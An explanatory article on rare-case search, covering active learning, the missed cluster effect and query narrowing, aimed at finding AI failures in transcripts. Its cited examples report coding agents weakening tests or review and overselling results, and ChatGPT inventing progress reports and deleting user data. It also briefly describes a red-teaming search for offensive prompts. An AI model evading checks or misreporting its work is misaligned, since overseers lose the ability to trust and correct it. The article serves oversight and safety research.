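# Tunnel vision in the search for rare cases: why searches return variants of what they have found, and how to widen them

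## Searching a large pool with few expert labels

Rare-case search means finding the few items that matter in a large collection when only an expert can identify them, and the expert has time to check only a small fraction. Banks search card payments for fraud, chemists search libraries of compounds for drugs, lawyers search company files for evidence, and AI developers search records of their models' behaviour for failures. After the first successes, these searches tend to return more and more items like the ones already found, while whole groups of relevant items elsewhere in the collection go unchecked.

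Suppose a safety team has 10,000 transcripts of an AI model at work, and its reviewers have time to read 100. They want to find the transcripts in which the model did something harmful. The 10,000 transcripts are the *pool*. A reviewer's verdict on one transcript is a *label*, and the 100 labels the team has time for are its *budget*. A harmful transcript is a *positive*, and the share of positives in the pool is the *prevalence*. If the prevalence is 1%, the pool holds 100 positives. A random sample of 100 transcripts will then contain one positive on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none.

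Real pools look much like this. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions in which AI agents wrote code for users. Of the public sessions, 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion, where the agent weakens tests or review without the user's permission, and 1.8% contained severe overselling, where the agent claims more success than the record supports.

Transluce had a language model judge every session but still needed people to read some of them. The judge worked from a written rubric for each behaviour, and the team chose its two behaviours by reading individual sessions first. A kind of misconduct that nobody had noticed would have had no rubric. The rubrics also needed several rounds of correction against transcripts that people had checked. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and partner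 organisations, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) similarly advise that automated scanners work best with human validation, and that reviewers should sample large datasets because reading every transcript is impractical. OpenAI combines automated and human review for its internal coding agents, as Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews finished sessions, and people read the suspicious ones.

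### The search loop

A search usually starts from a few positives that somebody already has. These are its *seeds*. A scoring model cannot learn what a positive looks like without examples, and random reading supplies them slowly: Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, put the price at 1,000 labels for about ten positives when the prevalence is 1%. So people find seeds by keyword, or take them from a past incident. Then the loop runs:

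1. Train a scoring model on all the labels so far. For any item *x* in the pool, the model gives an estimate of P(positive | *x*), the probability that *x* is positive.
2. Rank the unlabelled items by some selection rule, usually one that uses these estimates.
3. Give the top *b* items to the expert and record the verdicts.
4. Add the new labels to the old ones and go back to step 1, until the budget runs out.

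The team with 100 labels might use ten for seeds and the other 90 in nine rounds of ten. If it always checks the items with the highest P(positive | *x*), its search is *greedy*.

Lawyers use the same loop to find relevant documents in litigation. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a version that needs only a short query, a topic description or a single relevant document to start. After that, the user only judges the documents the system retrieves, until they have seen substantially all of the relevant ones.

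The weak point is where the seeds come from. Silcock and Löwe give the example of searching for news about contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to be a useful keyword, and coverage that uses the more precise-looking "birth control" leans heavily towards Catholic perspectives. Dubois and colleagues met a similar problem when they looked for AI agents that had refused parts of a cybersecurity test. They scanned the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few cases. Reading the transcripts then showed that models refused in varied language, especially across model generations, and that some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. Searchers usually don't know what their seeds have left out, so they can't look for it directly.

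### Collecting positives is a different aim from training a classifier

Much of the research on this loop concerns ordinary *active learning*, which aims to train an accurate classifier rather than to find rare cases. The selection rule therefore favours items whose labels would improve the model most, often those with P(positive | *x*) near 0.5. Labelling an item that the model already rates at 99% improves the model very little.

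In *active search* the positives themselves are the product, and the 99% item is an excellent choice. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, write the value of a set of labels D as

u(D) = Σ yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if the *i*-th item checked is positive and 0 if it is not. They argue that catching a fraudster or discovering a cancer drug is worth money, whereas an accurate model is useful only if it helps to locate more such items. A search can do very well by this measure and leave behind a model that is wrong about large parts of the pool. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, use the same sum with a fixed budget of T queries. It counts positives and nothing else, so a near-copy of the last find earns as much as a find of an entirely new sort.

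Two ways of choosing which images to label can produce equally good classifiers but find very different numbers of positives. Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, searched a pool of 639,906 images for 450 rare concepts, one at a time. Each search began with five positive and 95 negative examples and had a budget of 2,000 labels. Checking the likeliest positives and checking the most uncertain images produced classifiers with almost the same mean average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives), at 0.693 and 0.695. But checking the likeliest positives found 74.5% of the positives, while checking the most uncertain images found 57.2%. The choice does not always matter. On another collection, with noisier labels and mostly rarer concepts, both rules found about 35%.

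Estimating how often a model fails is a different task from finding its failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) contrasts active testing, which estimates a model's performance efficiently, with the discovery of failures that a first, shallow evaluation missed. A team could know quite precisely that 1% of its transcripts are harmful and still have found very few of them.

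### Distance, variants and failure types

Judging whether a search is stuck near its first finds requires a way to measure how near two items are. Computers usually compare items through *embeddings*. A trained model turns each item into a list of numbers, and items with similar content get similar lists. The distance between two items is the distance between their lists, treated as points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Coleman and colleagues used 256 numbers per image in one of their experiments.

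A *cluster* is a group of positives that lie close together on this map and apart from other positives. Some rare classes form one tight cluster, while others are scattered. Coleman and colleagues also tested a faster search that looked only among the nearest neighbours of images already labelled. It did much better on "monster truck" and "blackberry" than on "electric blue" and "meal", whose examples were scattered.

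Harmful behaviour by an AI model is probably more like "meal". *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) lists failures that OpenAI found in ChatGPT conversations. In one, the assistant insisted on the wrong earthquake. In another, it promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and then invented progress reports. It also wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted a user's data, and coached someone who wanted to make a girl cry. A search for wording similar to one of these failures would not find the others. OpenAI found them by looking for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, a signal that was easy to measure and did not depend on the subject. Those conversations were about twice as likely to break the company's published rules for its models.

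These are different *failure types*. A failure type is a set of failures with one underlying cause, which one repair would remove. A *variant* is another example of a known type. A second macro that deletes rows because the assistant didn't ask what the user meant is a variant of the first, while the invented progress reports are a new type.

Clusters often match failure types, but not always. In Transluce's data, a single user accounted for 41 of the severe monitor-evasion cases, almost half of the total, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit rules for code review, which the agents then broke. A search that began in those sessions could collect dozens of positives from one person's work, and some of the 41 may well have separate causes. The same type of failure can also fall into different clusters. In another session, an agent reasoning in Russian switched off type checking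 across two directories to get past errors quickly. Some embeddings would place that transcript far from an English one with the same fault. Distance is a useful clue to whether two failures share a cause, but deciding requires judging whether the same repair would fix both, much as software testers must decide whether two crashes come from one bug.

### Forty positives of one type, or of four

The table continues the example of the 10,000 transcripts, with invented numbers. The 100 positives belong to four failure types, each forming one cluster, and each search has found 40 positives.

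| Failure type | Positives in the pool | Narrow search found | Broad search found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disables a test or review step | 50 | 40 (80%) | 16 (32%) |
| Reports work that it never did | 20 | 0 (0%) | 10 (50%) |
| Deletes data after an unclear request | 20 | 0 (0%) | 9 (45%) |
| Helps a user to manipulate someone | 10 | 0 (0%) | 5 (50%) |
| **All types** | **100** | **40 (40%)** | **40 (40%)** |

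*Recall* is the share of all positives that a search has found, and it is 40% for both searches. *Recall by cluster* is the same share within one cluster, and it differs between the two searches. If the team fixes everything the narrow search found, the causes of 50 harmful transcripts remain, and the team has no sign that they exist. The broad search gives the team examples to work from in all four clusters.

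Whether the narrow result is bad depends on how the positives will be used. A bank that recovers money from every fraudulent payment it finds gains as much from the fortieth payment of one type as from the first. A team that repairs the underlying faults gains much less from the fortieth example, although extra examples help it diagnose a fault and test the repair.

This distinction is old in data mining. In *Mining with Rarity*, Weiss distinguishes a rare class, such as cancer among blood-test results, from a rare case within that class, such as an uncommon form of cancer. In the diagram illustrating this, the rare class has five parts. One is fairly common, and the classifier completely misses one of the other four.

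Silcock and Löwe measured the effect on real social media comments, searching for hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of the pool. All 50 positive seeds were attacks on Muslims, but 240 of the 424 positives in the pool were attacks on other groups. Over the next 1,000 labels, a rule that checked the most uncertain comments found 69 positives on average, about 27 of them attacks on the omitted groups. A rule that checked the comments least like those already labelled found 101, including 94 attacks on the omitted groups. Recall for the omitted groups was therefore roughly 11% with the first rule and 39% with the second.

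The classifiers trained on these labels differed even more. On comments held back for testing, the first recognised 2% of the hate speech against the omitted groups and the second 55%. The usual summary score, F1, would not reliably have revealed this difference. It combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are positive. BADGE, a method that mixes uncertainty with variety, and the method that reached 55% both had F1 scores not significantly below the best in the comparison, yet BADGE's classifier recognised only 10% of the hate speech against the omitted groups.

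Other results are more reassuring. In a second task, Silcock and Löwe seeded the search with world news but not sport, and every method except random sampling produced a classifier that recognised 86–91% of the sports articles. On the much harder hate-speech task, precision stayed below 0.2 with every method. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, simulated legal reviews of topics with several facets and found that the loop reached high recall on each facet, as well as overall. So a search that starts with one kind of case can still find others. But legal reviewers continue until they have seen nearly everything relevant, and a team with 100 labels has to stop long before that.

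### Red teaming: a pool that the searcher writes

*Red teaming* means probing an AI system to make it fail, so that its developers can study and repair the failures. It is the same search problem, except that the searcher writes the items. Each item is a prompt, which is positive if the model's response is a failure. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, state the aim as finding as many diverse positives as possible within a fixed number of queries to the model.

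Their method shows how close the two problems are. It starts from a pool of existing inputs, in one case a million lines generated by a language model. A scoring model uses sentence embeddings to predict which lines will draw an offensive reply. The program tries a batch, updates the scoring model and chooses another batch. One version only picks lines from the pool, while another also replaces words in the lines it picks, so it can find prompts that weren't in the pool. With 20,000 queries to the chatbot BlenderBot-3B, the editing version found more than three times as many positives as the methods Lee and colleagues compared it with, and its positives were more diverse. A classifier for offensive language supplied the labels, so the search was limited by the number of queries rather than by expert time.

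When the searcher can write new items, recall is undefined because there is no fixed total of positives. Red teams can instead report *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce a failure. They can also report *coverage*, the share of a stated space, such as a list of topics, that their attempts have reached. Like a plain count of positives, attack success rate doesn't distinguish variants of a known failure from new kinds of failure. Variants are especially easy to produce in red teaming. When one prompt works, changing a name or a single word often produces another that works, and each one raises the rate.

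## Why greedy search stays near its first finds

A greedy search corrects only one of the two mistakes that its scoring model can make. If the model scores an item too high, the expert checks it and labels it negative, which makes the next version of the model a little better. If the model scores an item too low, nobody checks it, so the mistake is never discovered. Over many rounds, the model becomes accurate about the kind of item the search started with but does not improve on other kinds.

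### How early labels steer later ones

One simple model scores a transcript by adding up the weights that training has given to its words. If an AI agent switched off a failing test in every seed, words such as "skip" and "assert" get high weights, because they are common in the seeds and rare in the rest of the pool. The top of the ranking then fills with other transcripts about tests. The expert reads ten of these and finds that four are positive. The ten new labels help the model separate agents that switched off a test from agents that repaired one, so the next ten transcripts are a better selection of the same sort. A transcript in which the agent invented a progress report contains few of the high-weight words, so its score is low in the first round and stays low in later rounds.

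That low score comes partly from the way the loop starts. The version that Cormack and Grossman built for legal documents needs no irrelevant examples at the start. Instead, the program draws 100 random documents and treats them as "not relevant" for one round, so that the model has something to contrast with the seed. It trains the model, drops the random documents, sends the highest-scoring document to the reviewer, and draws another 100 random documents for the next round. Each batch for the reviewer is about a tenth larger than the one before.

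When positives are rare, treating the random hundred documents as negative is a good guess, since nearly all of them are. But the hundred sometimes includes a positive, and the model trains on it as a negative for that round. Drawing a new hundred each round keeps the program from repeating the same mistake indefinitely.

A missed cluster can also lie where the model is most confident that there are no positives. *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* (Tomanek, Laws and colleagues, 2009) describes three groups of items along a line, with seeds only in the first two. The model draws its boundary between those two groups and confidently puts the third in the same class as the second, because the third is even further from the boundary. The model is wrong if the third group belongs with the first.

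Dataiku's *Isolated cluster and bad init*, a short programming example, reproduces the problem with 1,000 artificial points: 500 negatives, a main group of 400 positives and an isolated group of 100 more. The starting labels include no points from the isolated group, and a rule that checked the most uncertain points never chose one during the run. A greedy rule would have done no better at the start, because the isolated positives lie further from the main group than most of the negatives do along the direction the model uses to separate the classes. The model therefore ranks them among the points least likely to be positive.

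### An example with three clusters

A pool of 10,000 transcripts contains 100 positives, with 60 in cluster A, 30 in B and 10 in C. The seeds are older transcripts from outside the pool, and all resemble A. The model gives a high score to the 150 transcripts around A, of which 60 (40%) are positive, and the same low score to the other 9,850. Its scores don't separate positives from negatives within the 150. If 100 transcripts can be labeled, greedy search picks all of them from near A and finds 100 × 0.4 = 40 positives on average.

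| Cluster | Positives in the pool | Expected finds after 100 labels | Recall by cluster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| B | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| **All** | **100** | **40** | **40%** |

Each of these choices was correct by the greedy rule. The 9,850 transcripts elsewhere contain 40 positives, so a random one of them has a 0.4% chance of being positive, about a hundredth of the chance near A. The team sees a hit rate of about 40% throughout, forty times what random reading would give, but a search that had missed no clusters could produce exactly the same record.

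A better model would find more positives, but the search would probably still miss B and C. If the model ranked the 150 transcripts around A perfectly, the search would find all 60 of A's positives with its first 60 labels. If it then spread the other 40 labels at random over the rest of the pool, it would have only about a 15% chance of finding anything in B or C.

With a larger budget, the search exhausts the neighbourhood of A after 150 labels, and the hit rate drops from 40% to 0.4%. If the remaining scores carry no information, finding the first positive outside A takes about 240 more labels on average. A team that stops after 50 or 100 fruitless labels will probably conclude, wrongly, that it has found nearly everything.

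Experienced searchers do misjudge their recall this badly. Cormack and Grossman recount an evaluation by Blair and Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals wrote search queries for 51 requests and kept searching until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents. About 80% of what they retrieved was relevant, but they had found only about 20% of the relevant documents. They had no scoring model, so the cause was different, but they too could not see the documents that their searches never returned.

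### The missed cluster effect

Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006), in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*, gave this kind of failure its usual name, the *missed cluster effect*. In a collection of Reuters news articles, they found that about a third of the relevant documents were in missed clusters after 100 rounds of active learning. They also asked how a team can know whether a classifier is good enough to use. A team can't tell from the labels, because the search determined which items were labeled. They gave evidence that no general and efficient method removes this bias.

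A year later, the same three researchers, Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, tried a partial fix in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*. They split 400,001 Reuters articles into a pool to search and a set for testing the classifiers. They searched for 43 categories, the rarest covering 0.004% of the articles and the most common 47%. Each search began with five positive and five negative articles, chosen at random, and ran for 200 rounds.

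These experiments used *uncertainty sampling*, which checks the items the model is least certain about, rather than greedy search. The two rules behave differently around the first cluster, but both can miss a distant one. If the model gives its members a 2% probability of being positive, neither rule selects them, because they are neither likely positives nor uncertain cases.

In one category, GVIO (Reuters' code for war and civil war), the final classifier recognised 54% of the relevant test articles, while a classifier trained on all the labels in the pool recognised 77%. A classifier with so many more labels should do better anyway, so the gap doesn't prove that the search had missed a cluster. The results of the repair are stronger evidence that it had. After 50 rounds, the program picked ten words that were especially common in the labelled articles and appeared in roughly half of them.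 From then on it considered only unlabelled articles containing at least one of those words, and it picked new words each round. For GVIO, relevant articles were about 15 times as common in this subset as in the whole unlabelled pool, and the current classifier was wrongly rejecting most of them. The search had therefore been passing over a sizeable group of relevant articles that ten common words were enough to locate.

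With the repair, recall for GVIO rose from 54% to about 69%, a relative gain of 28%, while precision fell from 83% to about 76%. The average relative gain in recall over all 43 categories was only 5.1%, which would raise a recall of 50% to about 52.6%. Medium-sized categories gained most, and the three largest lost a little accuracy.

The smallest categories didn't gain at all, but this may be weak evidence about the repair. In most of them, both versions of the search ended with exactly the same number of positives, possibly because the pool held no more. The rarest category would have had about eight articles in a pool of 200,000, and five of those would have been seeds.

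The Reuters results also show that high precision doesn't rule out low recall. For one category, coded I36102, every test article that the ordinary classifier flagged was relevant, but it flagged only 6% of the relevant articles. Checking only the flagged articles would not have revealed the ones it missed. After 200 rounds, the classifier had 15 positive examples, so its low recall could be due to too few examples or to a missed cluster.

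### When a whole class goes missing

Tomanek and colleagues studied a more severe version, the *missed class effect*, in which the search overlooks an entire category. They trained a program to mark names and technical terms in text, using uncertainty sampling to choose what a human annotator should label next. For one dataset, they mixed news with biomedical writing to make this effect likely. Cancers were the common class and people were the rare one, with 9.4 cancer words for each person word, and no sentence contained both.

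They then started one search from 20 sentences that contained neither class. The program soon learned to mark cancers, but it kept missing people. When it chose single words, this lasted for more than 4,000 words of labelling, and when it chose whole sentences, for almost 30,000. If the annotators had stopped before then, performance on the common class would have looked reasonably good. During this period the model assigned high confidence to its wrong answers about people, so the program didn't select them for labelling.

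The search came to include people's names by accident. From time to time the model was unsure whether a word from a person's name was a cancer term, so the program sent it to the annotator. The correct label made the model less confident about similar words, so the program selected more of them, and the model then became much better at recognizing people's names. Tomanek and colleagues expect such accidents to be more likely when the two classes resemble each other and very unlikely when one class is extremely rare.

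The dataset was artificial and the seeds were deliberately bad, so this result shows that a search can miss a class for a long time, but not how often this happens. Random seeds could miss a class too. About 7% of the sentences in the dataset mention a person, so 20 random sentences would include none of these about 23% of the time.

On real biomedical text, the result depended on how much text the annotator labelled at a time. Genes were the common class and genetic variations were the rare class, and 26% of the sentences that mentioned a gene also mentioned a variation. When the program chose whole sentences, the annotator labelled variations while labelling genes, and the problem almost disappeared. When the program chose single words, it was still late to start learning the rare class.

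A safety team could benefit in the same way if its reviewers noted every fault in a transcript, not only the one that put it at the top of the list. This helps only with faults that occur together.

### Legal searches that reached every facet

The best evidence against the missed cluster effect comes from legal search, where the loop is greedy. Cormack and Grossman's study of multi-faceted topics, mentioned earlier, addressed a common worry among lawyers that automated review misses documents in unusual formats or on obscure issues. In *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2018) explain that the result held whether the facets were file types or sub-topics. They suggest that the search may find some facets sooner than others, but that once those documents become scarce, it moves on to the next facet until it has found them all.

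A larger test was the 2016 round of TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a yearly evaluation of search methods. It used 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's eight years as governor of Florida and 34 topics, such as "Slot Machines" and "Billboards". Assessors sorted the relevant emails for each topic into folders of their own choosing, about ten per topic and 348 in all. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) reports how a greedy program performed when it started with only the topic's title and was told whether each email it submitted was relevant. The table gives its recall over whole topics and its average recall over folders. R is the number of relevant emails in a topic.

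| Emails reviewed | Recall over whole topics | Average recall over folders |
|---|---:|---:|
| R | 68% | 67% |
| R + 100 | 79% | 77% |
| 2R | 86% | 86% |
| 2R + 1,000 | 96% | 96% |

The three-cluster example, like the first row, has as many labels as positives. Its overall recall was 40%, but its average recall over the three clusters was only 22% (67%, 0% and 0%). If the Florida searches had regularly behaved like that, the figures in the right-hand column would be far lower than those in the left-hand one. So greedy searches didn't generally neglect whole facets of these topics, even early on.

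The averages could still hide a few bad cases. If the program had missed ten of the 348 folders completely, the average would have fallen by less than three percentage points. Facets that earlier searches never reached also have no folder, because assessors judged only the emails those searches had found, partly by similar machine-learning methods. Grossman and colleagues answer that the programs did similarly well on collections that other people had labelled independently. That is reassuring about overall recall, but it doesn't test coverage of facets, because only the Florida emails had folders.

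Roitblat (2020), in *Is there something I'm missing?*, is even more optimistic. He argues that lawyers need the facts in a collection, not every document that repeats them. His collection held 1,676 short social media posts containing slights against minority groups, and 2,000 other posts. He used a statistical method to sort the posts with slights into 100 topics by their words. When he stopped a greedy search at 81.3% recall, it had found at least one post from every topic.

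This test was easy to pass. About 46% of the pool was positive, so even a small random starting set would contain positives from many topics, which would not be true in a search for rare failures with 100 labels. A single post was also enough for a topic to count as covered. A search that found 81% of the posts regardless of topic would miss every post in a topic of five only about once in 4,000 times. The 314 posts that the search missed came from 92 of the 100 topics, which suggests that these topics had little to do with how easy a post was to find.

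### What decides whether a search moves on

A greedy search leaves cluster A when the highest score among A's unchecked items falls below the highest score anywhere else:

max P(positive | *x*) for unchecked *x* near A < max P(positive | *x*) for unchecked *x* elsewhere

In the three-cluster example this doesn't happen within 100 labels. The legal searches probably did better because both sides of the inequality were more favourable.

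Shared vocabulary raises the right-hand side. An email about licensing slot machines and one about their legality may go into different folders, but both are likely to contain the words "slot machines". A model trained on one folder therefore scores emails in the other well above ordinary email. The missed cluster effect is probably much weaker in such a collection than in a pool of AI failures whose types share hardly any words.

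Working through the first cluster lowers the left-hand side, but the effect depends on the search rule. Greedy search removes each positive it finds from the list, so once the good candidates are gone, it has to look elsewhere. Uncertainty sampling leaves the obvious positives unchecked and keeps refining the boundary around them, which can take a very long time in a large pool. The Reuters experiments may therefore overstate the danger for a greedy search with plenty of labels. Cormack and Grossman also cite a comparison by Lewis and Gale, in which checking the most likely positives worked well when positives were rare, while uncertainty sampling generally worked better when they were common.

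The budget determines whether the search exhausts its first cluster. In *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*, Cormack and Grossman (2016) note that the labelling effort needed for high recall grows in proportion to the number of relevant documents, so high recall is worth pursuing only when the stakes are high. Grossman and Cormack recommend a simple stopping rule for legal searches, which ends the review only when negative labels outnumber positive ones by more than 1,000.

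In the three-cluster example, that rule would keep the search going for about 970 labels after it had emptied A's neighbourhood. Even if the scores elsewhere carried no information, the search would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one positive from B or C in that time, and that positive would then draw the search towards its own cluster. The long run of negatives works as a random check on the rest of the pool, but it uses almost ten times the safety team's entire budget.

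The seeds matter much more when the budget is small. Cormack and Grossman started their searches from the top result of a keyword search, a random relevant document, or the text of the legal request, and the choice made little difference once recall was very high. A search that stops at 100 labels ends before it can recover from a poor start. In Silcock and Löwe's hate-speech experiment, even 50 positive seeds were a poor start, because all of them attacked the same group.

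Choosing seeds at random from all the positives helps, but it can still miss whole clusters. In the three-cluster example, five random positives would include none from B about 16% of the time and none from C about 58% of the time. Even 20 would miss C almost one time in ten. A team can only collect random positives by reading at random, which is too slow for a budget of 100 labels.

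## How feedback from early results narrows a query

A search query can narrow much like the scoring models described above. Many search systems use *relevance feedback*, in which the user marks some of the first results as relevant or irrelevant and the system rewrites the query to match those judgements. This helps when the first query was too short or used different words from the documents. But if the first relevant results all cover one part of a topic, the new query favours that part, and so do the next results.

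### Rocchio's update

The classic method, which Rocchio published in 1971, treats the query and each document as a list of numbers, one for each word. After the user has marked some results, the system computes:

new query = *a* × old query + *b* × average of relevant results − *c* × average of irrelevant results

The constants *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each part counts. A word common in the relevant results gains weight, even if the user never typed it. Many versions set *c* to zero, so only the relevant results change the query.

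*A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs* (Jedidi and Lin, 2026) still uses this formula for both word and embedding searches. For embeddings, it gives the old query a weight of 0.4 and the average of the results a weight of 0.6. A safety team that searched its transcripts with those settings would give its first finds more weight than its own description of what it wanted.

The formula also averages all the relevant results into a single point. That works well if the relevant documents resemble each other. If they form several clusters, the average lies closest to whichever cluster supplied most of the results.

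### Copper mines in Chile

Most people don't bother to mark which results are relevant. *Pseudo-relevance feedback*, or blind feedback, doesn't need them to: the system runs the query, assumes that the top few results are relevant, updates the query and searches again. *Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop* (Harman and Buckley, 2009) describes a six-week workshop in 2003 that tested this method on eight search systems and 150 topics. Average performance rose by 10–20%, although feedback made the results worse on some topics.

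The textbook section *Pseudo relevance feedback* (2008) gives an example of this method going wrong. If someone searches for copper mines and the top results are all about mines in Chile, the updated query may drift towards documents about Chile.

Three numbers per document are enough to show this, one each for copper mines, Chile and Zambia. The query is (1, 0, 0) and the average top result is (1, 0.8, 0). With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the new query is (2, 0.8, 0). The system ranks documents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. For a document about copper mines in Chile, (1, 1, 0), the new score is

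(2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) / (√(2² + 0.8²) × √(1² + 1²)) = 2.8 / 3.05 = 0.92

The last column of the table shows what happens if the system repeats the update three more times and the top results are always documents like that one.

| Document | Original query | After one update | After four updates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copper mines in Chile (1, 1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Copper mines in Zambia (1, 0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
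| Chile, but no copper mines (0, 1, 0) | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The first two documents start with equal scores. After one update, the Zambian document ranks below the other because it lacks a word that the query now gives weight to. After four updates, it also ranks below a document that has nothing to do with copper.

### Drift and narrowing

The table shows two harms. *Query drift* is movement off the topic, which brings in irrelevant documents such as the one in the last row. Narrowing happens within the topic, when the query favours one aspect and relevant documents about other aspects rank lower. Kurland, Lee and Domshlak (2006), in *Better than the Real Thing?*, make a similar distinction between query drift and poor *aspect recall*, where the top results completely miss important aspects of what the user wants. They say this happens because systems take feedback from only a few documents,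 to keep out irrelevant ones, and because those few are the documents that most resemble a short and possibly incomplete query.

Correct human labels largely fix drift, because an expert would reject a document about Chilean politics and the system could subtract it from the query. But the labels don't prevent narrowing. Every document about a Chilean copper mine is relevant, so the expert approves them all, and the query moves towards Chile exactly as it did without an expert.

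Rejected documents can undo some of the narrowing. If the expert had also rejected results that averaged (0, 1, 0), setting *c* to 0.5 would reduce the weight on Chile from 0.8 to 0.3. The Chilean documents would then score 0.80 instead of 0.92, and the Zambian documents 0.70 instead of 0.66. But this depends on the search returning irrelevant documents about Chile while the expert can still label more.

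In one of the workshop's experiments, systems learned only from those of their top results that assessors had judged relevant. The best system's average precision was 0.370, compared with 0.226 with its usual blind feedback. Some of that gain probably came from moving the judged documents themselves up the list. After about six relevant documents, adding more helped less, and certain relevant documents made every system's results worse. Harman and Buckley do not settle on a reason, but narrowing is one possibility.

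Another of the workshop's experiments suggests, though, that average precision is a poor test for narrowing. Researchers grouped the top 100 results into clusters and gave five systems the cluster with the most relevant documents as their only source of feedback. All five scored 9% to 44% higher than with their usual blind feedback. This doesn't show that a narrow source is better, because the chosen clusters probably also held a smaller share of irrelevant documents, but it does show that a search's average precision can improve even when it learns from a single cluster.

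Early results are also biased toward the query's own wording. Albishre (2026), in *Breaking the Top-k Assumption in Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, examined 97 queries with BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the query words they contain. Relevant documents in the top ten contained about 76% of the query's words on average, while relevant documents at ranks 51–100 contained about 60%. Feedback from the top ten therefore draws mostly on documents that already use the searcher's vocabulary.

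Albishre also found that the top ten results contained 7.2% of all the relevant documents, out of a possible 13%, since there were about 79 relevant documents per query. For blind feedback, it is more worrying that 43% of the top ten were irrelevant.

### Keeping the query on its topic

Most remedies target drift. In an early one, Mitra, Singhal and Buckley (1998, cited by Kurland and colleagues) cleaned up the set of documents that the system learns from by applying Boolean filters, which admit only documents with a required combination of words, and by analyzing which words occur together. A filter that required both "copper" and "mine" would keep out most pages on Chilean politics but let through the pages on Chilean copper mines, so the query would still narrow.

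Another remedy is to run the original query alongside the expanded one and combine their results. Zighelnic and Kurland (2008) tested this in *Query-drift prevention for robust query expansion*. The combination performed significantly better than the original query alone, and was more robust than the expanded query, which does worse than the original for many searches.

This also limits narrowing, but only partly. In the copper example, if the system averaged each document's scores from before and after the first update, the Chilean document would get 0.81 and the Zambian one 0.68. The gap between them would be half as large as with the new query alone.

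Kurland and colleagues tested a similar correction. Their method used the top documents as new queries, then did the same with the results, for up to five rounds. Mixing each document's final score with its match to the original query raised average precision on all three test collections, by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Recall within the first 1,000 results rose by about 3 to 8 points. With the correction, the method worked best with more rounds, which helped it reach more relevant documents without losing precision.

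### Reaching the other aspects

The same researchers tried to improve aspect recall by clustering every document with its closest neighbours before the search began. A document could then score well because its cluster matched the query, even if few of the query's words appeared in it. For example, an article about pits and smelters in Zambia that never used the phrase "copper mine" could score well if a neighbouring article used it.

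The table gives recall within the first 1,000 results. Rocchio's update here used blind feedback.

| Collection | Original query | Rocchio's update | Clusters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AP89 | 49% | 58% | 64% |
| AP88+89 | 67% | 76% | 80% |
| LA+FR | 49% | 52% | 57% |

Kurland and colleagues say the gains in recall partly support the idea that clusters help with missing aspects. But overall recall can rise even if the search finds no new aspects. A depth of 1,000 results is also far beyond what a team with 100 labels could check.

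If the relevant results fall into several clusters, *Multimedia Systems*, a set of lecture notes, recommends instead running a separate query for each cluster and merging the results. This can greatly raise the scores of documents in a small cluster. Suppose the user has marked nine Chilean documents and one Zambian document as relevant. A single Rocchio update gives the next Zambian document a score of 0.68, against 0.93 for a Chilean one. A separate query built from the one Zambian example gives that next Zambian document 0.95. However, the method needs that first example, and in the original case the search hadn't found one.

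Collins-Thompson (2008) chooses new words for a query by weighing how useful and how risky each one is, under constraints that keep the aspects of the query covered and in balance. If no set of words meets the constraints, the system leaves the query unchanged. The constraints guard against an expansion that strengthens "copper" and neglects "mines", but if a searcher types only "copper mines", nothing in the query directs the system to Zambia in particular.

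The workshop's failure analysis is the most detailed evidence about missing aspects, and it suggests that the problem often doesn't start with feedback. The participants spent more than 1,000 hours reading the results of six systems on 45 topics, mostly ones on which the systems did poorly and differed widely. Although the systems returned different documents, *Why current IR engines fail* (Buckley, 2009) found that almost all of them failed for the same reason on 39 of the 45 topics. Two of the six systems used no feedback, so feedback can't have been the common cause.

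Buckley classified 26 of the 45 topics as cases where the systems had emphasised one part of the request and neglected another. For a request about observing the ocean from space, all the systems gave too little weight to the ocean. For one about disasters in transport tunnels, some concentrated on disasters and others on tunnels. The classification was one person's judgment, and the topics were not a random sample.

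These are mostly aspects that every relevant document must have, whereas Chile and Zambia are alternatives, and a relevant document needs only one of them. Buckley suggests that a system could check whether its top results cover each important aspect, give more weight to any that is missing or add synonyms for it, and search again. That could work for the ocean, which is in the request. But the same check on "copper mines" would find both words in every Chilean document and would not detect that Zambia was missing.

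### Language models as judges and writers

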